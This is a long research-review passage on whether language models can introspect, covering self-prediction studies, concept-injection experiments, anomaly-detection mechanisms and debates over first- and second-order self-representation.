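In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the response if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the real prompt in a separate conversation and compared its response with the prediction. They asked about a property rather than the response itself because a model could give the response by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and completing the sentence.

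Without special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common reply. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested all of them on new kinds of prompt:

| Model whose behaviour was the target | Predicting itself | Other model predicting it | Advantage |
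|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

GPT-4o and Llama each predict their own behaviour better than the other model does, so the advantage does not depend on which model is more capable. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

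Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. It was therefore not just repeating memorised facts about itself.

The skill was narrow. Models did no better than always guessing the most common reply when the property they had to predict depended on a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent. The training also did not consistently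 improve the models' results on other tests of self-knowledge.

### Comparing a model with its near-copies

A model's statements and its behaviour come from the same training, so they should match each other better than they match the behaviour of a very different model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that this similarity might explain some of the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. They therefore compared each model with nearly identical models, including versions that differed only in the random seed used for training.

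They tested 21 open models, with no extra training, on pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also measured its prompted preference by asking questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recording how strongly the model favoured each reply. They then correlated each model's prompted preferences with the direct preferences of every model, including itself. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's prompted preferences should correlate with its own direct preferences more strongly than similarity between models alone predicts.

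Near-copies of a model matched it about as well as it matched itself, and even within a single model the correlation never exceeded 0.25. After similarity between models was controlled for, models matched themselves slightly less well than expected. The same pattern appeared when models chose between two possible next words, even in sequences of random words, where there was no right answer for all the models to agree on.

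This is good evidence that models do not consult their own probabilities to answer such questions, but weaker evidence that they cannot, because the questions are about English and not about the model. Someone who knows she often writes "who" where the rule requires "whom" should still say that "whom" is correct. Similarly, a model with perfect access to its own probabilities might have no reason to use them here. The hypothetical questions in *Looking Inward* were about the model's own behaviour, so the two results are compatible.

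### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report an advantage in models without any training in self-prediction. Their set of tests, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model must:

- predict a particular word of its own reply, such as the third;
- predict how likely it is to choose each side of an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing;
- identify which of several similar questions produced one of its replies;
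- give clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model must then guess.

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). However, the other models had no training on the target's behaviour, and the researchers did not control for similarity between models. In the clue game, for example, two copies of a model share word associations, so the second copy could find the clues easy to interpret even if the first had represented nothing about how it would interpret them.

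The ethical dilemmas are more interesting, because a model probably cannot work through a long chain of reasoning before it writes a word. The researchers measured how far one set of probabilities was from another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × ln[p(i) / q(i)]

Suppose that after reasoning a model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. When it has to choose immediately it gives 0.9 and 0.1, and when it has to predict its eventual choice it gives 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence from the eventual choice is 0.31 for the immediate choice and 0.02 for the prediction. In GPT-5.2, the predictions were likewise much closer to the eventual choices than the immediate choices were. But in this example the prediction is closer only because it is less extreme. If reasoning tends to make a model's choices less extreme, any prompt that has the same effect will make the model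 seem able to predict them.

Naphade and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-32B. The two prompts began to produce different choices at layer 60. At that layer, the model spread its attention more widely over the text when predicting its eventual choice than when choosing immediately. Copying this wider attention pattern into the immediate choice reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference. The researchers call the mechanism attention diffusion and suggest that it makes the model analyse the dilemma more broadly.

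If this account is right, this part of the mechanism is first-order, because it takes in more of the dilemma and does not have to represent the model's own tendencies. Researchers could check this by asking the model what a careful person would conclude after long thought. If attention spread out just as much and the answer shifted in the same way, the effect would not depend on the question being about the model.

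### The Second Chance Game

In the second game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, a model is given a question from the baseline test, told that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one. Some of the earlier answers were in fact right. The model cannot see its earlier answer, so it has to predict that answer to avoid it. A model that can do this should change its answer.

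Models often change their answers when only the wording around a question changes, so Ackerman also measured how often they did so after a neutral message that the first response had been "lost in transmission". The score is the increase over this neutral rate, as a share of the largest possible increase:

score = (game rate − neutral rate) / (1 − neutral rate)

A model that changes 30 per cent of its answers after the neutral message and 51 per cent in the game scores 0.21 / 0.70, or 0.3.

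Many models scored above zero, but there are ways to change an answer without knowing what it was. Ackerman considers three, and tests their predictions on multiple-choice questions with models whose token probabilities were available:

| Strategy | Beats random guessing on questions it first got wrong | Switches to its original second choice more often than chance | Entropy of answers rises in the game |
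|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | No | No | No clear prediction |
| Choose an implausible answer | No clear prediction | No | No clear prediction |
| Add random noise | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Yes |
| Anticipate the original answer | No clear prediction | Yes | No clear prediction |

None of the models with raised scores seemed to be choosing at random. Most switched to their original second choice, but several did not do so reliably and may have picked implausible answers. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 passed both checks, but the entropy of their answers rose, so added noise could explain their scores. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had raised scores on both sets of questions that none of the three strategies explained. The same was true of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but only on the science questions.

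Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They also changed more often when they had been less certain at baseline. Ackerman finds this puzzling, because a model that can simulate its own answer should repeat that answer only when it is unsure what it would have been.

A fourth strategy would explain both findings. The model could treat the message that an earlier answer was wrong as evidence that the obvious answer is incorrect. Suppose a model considers A 60 per cent likely to be right, B 25, C 10 and D 5, and expects a competent test-taker to choose A 80 per cent of the time and B 15 per cent. When it learns that such a person was wrong, it should multiply the probability of each answer by the chance that the person chose something else. This gives 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 for A and 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.21 for B, so the model switches to B, its second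 choice. If it had started out 95 per cent sure of A, the same calculation would give 0.19 for A and no more than 0.04 for B, and it would keep its answer.

This reasoning needs only a public estimate of which answer people tend to give. Researchers could test whether the model reasons this way by telling it that the wrong answer came from somebody else. If the model switched just as often, the game would not show that it had anticipated its own answer. Questions on which the model usually disagrees with other models would be especially useful, because its own answer differs from the popular one.

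### What counts as introspection

Researchers who agree about such results can still disagree about whether to call them introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a deliberately undemanding definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report.

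Comșa and Shanahan give two examples. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described a writing process that included reading the poem aloud several times. It could not have done this, and was most likely imitating the way people describe writing. In the second, Gemini had to judge whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. At a low setting, it described its recent responses as consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

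Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition includes too much. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever without introspecting. They require introspection to use a process that is more reliable than any a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

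They also repeated the temperature test with four newer models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, but we can learn little from this comparison because none of them did better than chance.

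The requirement about computation is stricter than it looks, because an observer can find the second letter of Llama's response by giving Llama the prompt and reading the output. This should take no more computation than asking Llama for a prediction. Read literally, the definition may therefore exclude the self-prediction advantage reported in *Looking Inward*, although Song, Lederman and colleagues cite that result as evidence of privileged self-access.

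*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds two conditions. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written, which rules out the temperature case. The report must also be more than a direct translation of the state into words, as when an impulse to say "love" makes a model say it. This second condition comes closer to requiring second-order representation.

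Neither a causal link nor privileged access is enough to determine whether a system represents its own states. A system can represent them using only public evidence, and it can predict itself better than an outside observer can without representing itself.

### Running the same process again

A pocket calculator might have a fault that makes it show 54 for 7 × 8. If someone asks what it would show for 7 × 8, and it answers by doing the multiplication, it will correctly give 54. A working calculator that used the same method to predict the faulty one's output would give 56. The faulty calculator is therefore better at predicting its own output, although nothing in it represents the fault or the process of calculation.

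Binder and colleagues suggest that language models may predict themselves in a similar way, which they call self-simulation. To predict the second letter of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first work out the completion internally, perhaps "Fuji", and then find the second letter, "u". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that this gives the model privileged access but is not second-order, because the letter comes from the simulated word and not from a representation of how the model produced it.

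Self-simulation fits most of the results. It explains why models failed on long responses, which they could not produce internally before replying. It also explains why GPT-4o's predictions changed to match its new behaviour, since any change to the process that produces the behaviour would also change the simulation.

A first-order explanation can even account for why the predictions matched how often models gave each response. In an example from *Looking Inward*, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked to predict the second letter of its response, a perfect predictor should answer "a" 70 per cent of the time. A model will do this automatically if it carries the same mixture of animals forward to the step where it takes the second letter. It doesn't need to represent how likely it is to give each response.

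The same explanation applies when a model declines to answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether it knows something may generate possible answers internally and turn their probabilities into a statement of confidence. If it declines whenever no answer has a high probability, it will predict its own failures better than an outside observer can, but it will do so through the same internal competition between responses that could explain the Delegate Game results.

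A model may also have an advantage over an outside observer because it already works with its own activations, whose format another model has to learn to translate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal features did so better than other models, including more capable ones. The other models' explanations were better the more those models resembled the one being explained. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the models' design.

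### When the observer is too good

A model's failure to outperform an outside observer is also hard to interpret. When Xiao and colleagues showed Llama's answers to both Llama and Qwen, Qwen judged their correctness better. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5 per cent of the test questions correctly, about 5 points more than Llama. Llama might have had a useful private signal and still done worse because Qwen knew more of the right answers.

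An observer can also predict a model's behaviour more accurately by having better records. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models given a history of their own measured behaviour predicted their later behaviour with an average correlation of 0.19, while a separate model given the same history reached 0.28. The models did no better with their own history than with another model's. This is stronger evidence that they were not combining the record with private information.

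An observer that is a near-copy of the target model can predict the target by simulating itself, so the target can show an advantage only on the few questions where the two behave differently. Privileged access is therefore hardest to detect in the comparison that best controls for similarity.

These difficulties may partly explain why the results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction when two models of about 8 billion parameters learned to predict their own and each other's behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining itself. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from a different family that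 had given the same answer.

It would be more informative to ask whether combining a model's self-predictions with the observer's predictions improves accuracy. Suppose the observer is right 85 per cent of the time, the model is right about itself 80 per cent, and the combination is right 90 per cent. The model is 5 points less accurate than the observer, but its predictions contain information that the observer lacked.

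### Separating simulation from self-representation

Researchers could test whether self-prediction involves more than simulation by asking a model about something its simulated answer does not reveal. For example, a model that simulates its response to 36 + 36 gets 72, but that answer does not show whether it would recall the sum or calculate it. Researchers could establish which it does by examining its activations, then test whether it reports this more accurately than another model trained on the same examples.

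Asking a model how its answer would change is a partial test of this kind, because the model would have to simulate two responses and compare them. Llama predicted its reaction to "Are you sure?" no better than an outside observer did, as one would expect if models can simulate only one short step. A model with a general representation of how easily it changes its answer when challenged might have done better.

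Another approach is to try to change a model's predictions about itself without changing its behaviour. If the model predicts by simulation, it uses the same machinery that produces its answers, so changing that machinery should change both. If it has a separate representation of what it would do, researchers should be able to alter that representation so that the model mispredicts itself but behaves as before. They would have to check that they had not merely damaged a later step, such as finding the second letter of a word. Singh and colleagues treat this kind of separation as a practical sign of second-order representation, not as part of its definition.

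Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the opposite pattern, in which behaviour and reports share internal mechanisms. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. "Gregor Samsa", for instance, chose between washing machines according to random hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. In separate conversations, they asked the model to state the weights, which it had never seen. Early in training, its choices followed the hidden weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report the weights.

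The researchers then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that accurate reports drew on the same information as the choices and were not plausible guesses.

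Evidence that reports and choices share mechanisms does not favour a second-order representation, because simulation would also make them share mechanisms. The reports were also about what Gregor Samsa would prefer, which the model could represent as a fact about a character. Researchers could ask the model both what Samsa prefers and how it would weigh noise and price when choosing for him, then steer only its choices. If its account of its own choices changed but its account of Samsa's preferences did not, the model would be distinguishing Samsa's tastes from its own way of choosing.

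## Reports on internal states that researchers measure or change

Researchers can also test a model's access to its own states by changing its activations while it reads a question and asking whether it notices anything. The model can receive exactly the same words on two trials but be in a different internal state on each, so if its replies differ consistently, no cue in the question can explain the difference. Experiments on animals don't allow this kind of control. When Hampton withheld the picture at the start of a trial, he changed the monkey's memory by changing what it saw, so anyone watching the screen would also have known that the monkey could only guess.

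### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a test of this kind, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, in 2025. It has four steps:

1. The model reads "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread". Lindsey records its activations just before it replies and subtracts the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a concept vector, which represents what is distinctive about "bread".
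2. In a new conversation, the prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplies the concept vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations at one layer. The injection starts at the line break before the question and continues while the model replies. On control trials, Lindsey adds nothing.
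4. A second model grades the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept, and the claim must not come after the name.

It matters whether the model reports the injection before or after it writes about the injected concept. A model with "bread" added to its activations will tend to write about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own words.

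Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of injection trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, still far below 20 per cent. Models trained only to predict text, and not to act as assistants, had many false alarms and did no better on injection trials.

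Lindsey argues that when a model is asked whether it detects an injected thought, its answering "yes" is more significant than its naming the concept, because the injection may simply make the model more likely to say that word. The injected vector represents bread, not the answer "yes", so the model must first detect that the activity is unexpected. Lindsey takes this as indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but acknowledges that the experiments do not show this directly.

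### Could injection just make the model say "yes"?

An injection might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, perhaps by making it less sure of its usual reply. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 questions whose answer is "no", such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The model did not say "yes" more often. In another version of the experiment, the prompt let the model talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to detect an injection. It still detected 18 per cent of injections.

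Other results suggest that the model responds to disturbances in general. Sufficiently large random vectors, which represent no particular concept, led it to report a thought on 9 trials in 100. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, although the words the model then claimed to notice showed no clear pattern. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" replies from 20 to 42 per cent, but 2 replies in 50 suggested the model had noticed the concept.

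Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used control questions that more closely resembled the original. While injecting concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, they asked each one whether a different model, whose conversation it could read, had received an injected thought. At many injection layers, the models answered "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves, although they had no evidence about whether it had received one.

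The researchers also told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands. At one of the best layers for detection, and with the strongest injections, Qwen claimed to feel hands 29 per cent of the time. With the same settings, it agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias towards "yes" does not explain the whole effect at such layers. But these controls show that questions about penguins are too easy a test of that bias. An injection that does not change Qwen's answer about a well-known fact might still change its answer to a strange question about what a researcher has just done.

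In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the gap between a model's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence of direct access. They lost confidence in this after further tests. The question about another model was much longer, and when they asked Qwen an equally long question about itself, it also reported few injections at early layers. A shorter question about another model produced many more "yes" replies, though often still fewer than the question about the model itself.

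### Detecting a change but not its content

Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts at a range of layers and strengths, which gave 61,575 trials for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama. The detection and naming rates below are for each model's best layer, which for Qwen was layer 30 for detection and layer 70 for naming:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
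| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These percentages leave out incoherent replies, which were common at high strengths. There were also few control trials. Even if the real false-alarm rate were nearly 10 per cent, 30 trials could still produce no false alarms.

Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's standard example of a word, since the model gives it a probability of 97 per cent when prompted only with "Name a word". The models' other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant things.

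Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the detection mechanism is content-agnostic: it detects that something is odd but not what it is. The model then guesses the concept, and if it names the right one, this is because the injection also pushes it to talk about that concept. They compare this to the account of introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people make up plausible explanations for what goes on in their minds.

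Part of their argument is that the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they told the grader to be very lenient and count any related word as correct, such as "hamburger" for "food". The wrong guesses were therefore unrelated almost by definition. Stronger evidence is that the models named even a related word much less often than they detected an injection, and that a single word made up most of Qwen's errors.

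They also found that they could change how often Qwen named the injected concept without much changing how often it detected an injection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, it detected injections about as often at most layers, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. Replacing the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread", raised its naming rate by up to 17.7 points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Correct names also appeared later than wrong ones, about 43 words into the reply rather than 12 for injections at layer 35.

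A content-agnostic signal could still represent the model's own state, just as someone who notices that she has forgotten something, without knowing what, is still thinking about her memory. But the lack of content removes one reason for a second-order interpretation, because a model that reliably named the concept would seem to be describing its state in some detail.

### How an injection overcomes the default "no"

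In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injection leads to a "yes" in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and found two groups of features in later layers, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates promote the answer "no" and are most active without an injection. Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. Each evidence carrier responds to changes in a particular direction, but there are hundreds of thousands of them, so together they can respond to many different concepts.

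Gemma detected 39.5 per cent of injections in one test. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal values during an injection, this fell to 10.1 per cent. When they instead copied gate values from injection trials into trials with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Resetting the gates had much less effect on how often the model named the right concept. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the concept correctly 57.7 per cent of the time with the gates altered by the injection and 46.2 per cent with them reset.

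Many of the gates are active on ordinary text that contains or leads up to a negative answer. This suggests a first-order explanation that also fits the control questions. Suppose "no" has a default support of 3, "yes" has a support of 2, and an injection subtracts 2 from the support for "no". Knowledge about penguins adds 4 to "no", so the injection lowers its support from 7 to 5 and the model still answers "no". The question about injected thoughts adds nothing to "no", so its support falls from 3 to 1 and the model answers "yes". The question about hands might add a little to "no", which would make "yes" less common. On this account, the injection changes the balance between two replies, much as familiarity with a name seems to suppress the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

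Macar and colleagues ruled out a simpler version, in which some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection depended on one such direction, the model could detect at most one of the two injections. It detected both for 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs. The gates also become less active when the researchers either add or subtract a concept vector, so they respond to the size of a change in many directions.

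The ability to distinguish injections from control trials seems to come from the later stages of training. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, have released copies from each stage. The copy trained to imitate sample replies reported detecting thoughts 11.5 percentage points more often on control trials than on injection trials. The next copy, also trained to favour the better of two replies, reported detecting them 9.8 points more often on injection trials. Training on any one kind of material, such as mathematics or computer code, produced some of this improvement, so the model did not need examples about introspection.

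How often a model reports injections also depends on how willing it is to say "yes". When Macar and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, its detection rate for weaker injections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. They see this as evidence that refusal training hides an existing ability. The statistic d′, introduced earlier for reports of knowledge, gives a rough idea of how much the ability itself changed. If the true false-alarm rate was originally 0.1 per cent, d′ was about 1.85 before the change and 1.81 after it. The model may therefore have become more willing to report injections without getting better at detecting them. The improvement was clearer when the researchers trained a single vector to add to the model's activations, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts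 outside the training set and caused no false alarms.

Researchers can also train models directly to detect injections. Singh and colleagues note that a version of Qwen trained this way detected 95.5 per cent of injections without false alarms. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, examined a similarly trained version of Gemma 2 9B. The effects of different concept vectors started out pointing in different directions but turned towards a shared one as they passed through the layers. A shared direction could indicate that someone has altered the model's activations, whatever the concept. But the training may have created it, so it is not evidence that models without such training have one.

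### Learning to report labels taken from activations

Injections produce states that a model would never normally be in. Researchers can instead measure a state that arises naturally and see whether the model can report it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a score calculated from their own brain activity and learn to influence it. For instance, a person looking at pictures of spiders might see a score that rises with the brain's fear response.

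The language model's version uses short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. The researchers record the model's activations at one layer as it processes a sentence, and average them over the words to get a list of numbers, h. They choose a direction, w, and calculate the score

a = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

A sentence gets the label 1 if its score is above the median for all the sentences, and 0 otherwise. If h and w each had only two numbers, a sentence with h = (2, 1) would score 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). If the median were 1.5, its label would be 1.

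The researchers then show the model a series of labelled sentences, followed by a new sentence to label. They tell it in the prompt that the labels reflect the activity of its "brain", but not which direction they have chosen, so it has to work out from the examples what the labels track.

Llama 3.1 8B got better at this as it saw more examples. It did best on the direction that most clearly separated moral sentences from immoral ones. It also did fairly well on the directions along which its activations varied most, and worse on those along which they varied little. A simple classifier with access to all the activations did much better than the model on every direction. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model can monitor some of its activations but not most of them.

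The results for the moral direction have an obvious first-order explanation. If most of the sentences labelled 1 describe cruelty or cheating, the model can give the label 1 to any new sentence about bad behaviour. It would be classifying the sentence, and could do this equally well if a human judge had assigned the labels.

### Predicting the labels from the words

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh and colleagues tested this explanation. The task tests for privileged access only if the labels are hard to predict from the text and easy to predict from the activations. The text determines the labels in principle, because the same model produces the same activations whenever it reads the same words, but an observer with only the text may be unable to work out those activations.

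Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before using them to find a direction, so that the direction would have no connection with morality. The new direction was still a real feature of the model's activations, but it no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the sentences. When the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had to report labels based on it, the accuracy of both fell close to what they would have achieved by always giving the more common label.

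This result undermines the claim that the models were monitoring their activations in the original task, but it doesn't show that they can't monitor them. The relabelled test is very hard. Activations contain thousands of numbers, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to identify an arbitrary direction among them, even for a system that can read every number. A useful check would be to train a classifier on the full activations with the shuffled labels, using only the examples that the model saw, and measure how well it does.

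Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the labels for the directions along which activations varied most, using the model's representation of the words before its first layer had processed them. These classifiers did about as well as the model given the same number of examples, and sometimes better. The labels for these directions could therefore be predicted from public information, so the model's success on them is not evidence that it used anything else.

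They found the same problem in a related study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model's stored knowledge conflicted with what it had just read. For example, it might know that the capital of France is Paris but read that it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared in the model's activations and sorted the results into three levels, which the model had to report. Singh and colleagues' classifiers saw only the initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome":

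| Strength to report | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Always giving the most common level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer, Llama 3 70B | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| False answer, Llama 3 70B | 54% | 55% | 57% |
| Known answer, Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 57% | 42% |
| False answer, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 50% | 57% |

The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from 450 examples, while the models saw only 30. Still, the models' accuracy was so low that there is little success for privileged access to explain.

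### Telling an injection from a manipulated prompt

Public cues cannot explain the detection of concept injection in this way, because the words are the same on injection and control trials. Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection requires privileged access. They ask whether models detect changes to their activations specifically, or anything unusual. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but included an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept.

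In one version of the test, the models could report only an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and had few false alarms on ordinary trials, as Claude had. They also reported an injected thought when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt, but the other answer, "no intervention", would also have been wrong.

A second version added prompt manipulation as a third possible answer, and the models still could not reliably tell it apart from thought injection. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that someone had injected a thought. Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen 2.5 72B detected almost nothing in the first version and did little better in the second.

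This failure is less surprising given the layer at which Singh and colleagues injected the concepts. They used the settings that gave the most accurate detection, which for Llama meant layer 2 of 80. Activations at that depth still largely reflect individual words, so adding a concept may be much like adding a word to the text. Lindsey's injections worked best two thirds of the way through the network, and Macar and colleagues' best layer for Gemma was 37, which Singh and colleagues did not test. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts will probably produce much the same activations as an injection, in which case no model could tell the two apart.

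Confusing a strange prompt with a strange internal state does not rule out introspection either. Someone with a tune in her head may not know whether she heard it in a shop or thought of it unprompted, but she still knows it is there. Singh and colleagues treat telling the sources apart as a minimal requirement for second-order processing, which seems too strict. Their result is better evidence about what the signal normally tracks. If the signal responds equally to both sources, it probably does not represent the internal state specifically.

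Some of Lindsey's other experiments suggest that models can keep injected concepts separate from text. In one, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about while reading. Every model did better than chance on both tasks. But the second task only requires an association, so the model could answer with whichever word was most active, without representing anything about its own thoughts.

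In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model normally said it was an accident. It more often said it had meant to if Lindsey injected the concept of bread while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect, so the model's judgments about what it intended seem to depend on its earlier activity.

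This is a more promising case for second-order representation than detecting an anomaly, because the question is about what the model was going to do. But the injection may have made the sentence seem connected with bread. The model could then have judged that "bread" was a reasonable reply, which is a first-order judgement. Researchers could check this by telling the model that someone else gave the reply and asking whether it was natural. If the injection changed that answer just as much, the experiment would not show that the model had represented its own intention.

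### Is detecting an anomaly first-order or second-order?

Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections with an anomaly detector, which responds when activity differs from what the context would normally produce. Everyone in this debate can accept this explanation and still disagree about whether the detector's signal represents the model's own activity.

The argument for a second-order representation begins with the experiment's design, in which the words are the same on every trial and only the model's internal activity is unusual. A signal that appears when the activations change, and leads the model to report a change, seems to be about the activations. The gates in Gemma also partly meet the three requirements for a second-order representation. They carry information about whether an injection has occurred, and the model's reply depends on them. When the researchers copied in gate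 values from other trials, the model reported thoughts that nobody had injected, so the gates can apparently be wrong too.

The opposing argument is that a signal with an internal cause need not be about something internal. Someone who presses on her closed eye sees a patch of light. Pressure causes the experience, but her visual system represents a light, not the state of her retina. An injection might similarly cause a model to represent the conversation as odd. Predicting text requires sensitivity to misprints, false statements and sudden changes of subject, which all affect what is likely to come next. A mechanism that developed for this purpose could also respond to injections. Because the prompt says that a researcher may inject thoughts, the model could report an injected thought whenever it represented something as odd. If so, the gates' false alarm would be a mistake about the conversation.

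Singh and colleagues add that every computation in a language model uses its activations. A model processes its own activations when it decides whether a film review is positive, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. For introspection, they require a separate process that takes another of the model's computations as its subject, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot show that such a process exists. They think even Macar and colleagues' analysis of the circuit leaves both the first-order and the metacognitive explanations open.

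The first-order explanation currently fits the evidence better. Injections also make models more likely to claim that they have hands or that another model has received a thought, which would be strange if the signal specifically represented their own activations. The signal seems to contain little information about the injected concept, and in the one direct comparison, models could not tell an injection from a manipulated prompt. This evidence is not decisive, particularly because that comparison used very early layers. Under either explanation, though, the models have privileged access to the change, since nobody could detect it by reading the conversation.

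Researchers could use the gates to test the two explanations. They could put an out-of-place sentence into an ordinary conversation, leave the activations alone, and see whether the same gates become less active. They could also inject a concept and ask the model whether the text is odd. If the gates respond to odd text as they do to injections, and injections make the model say that ordinary text is odd, the signal probably reflects oddness in general. If the gates respond only to injections, and the model still describes the text as normal while reporting an injected thought, the signal would be much harder to explain without a representation of the model's own state.
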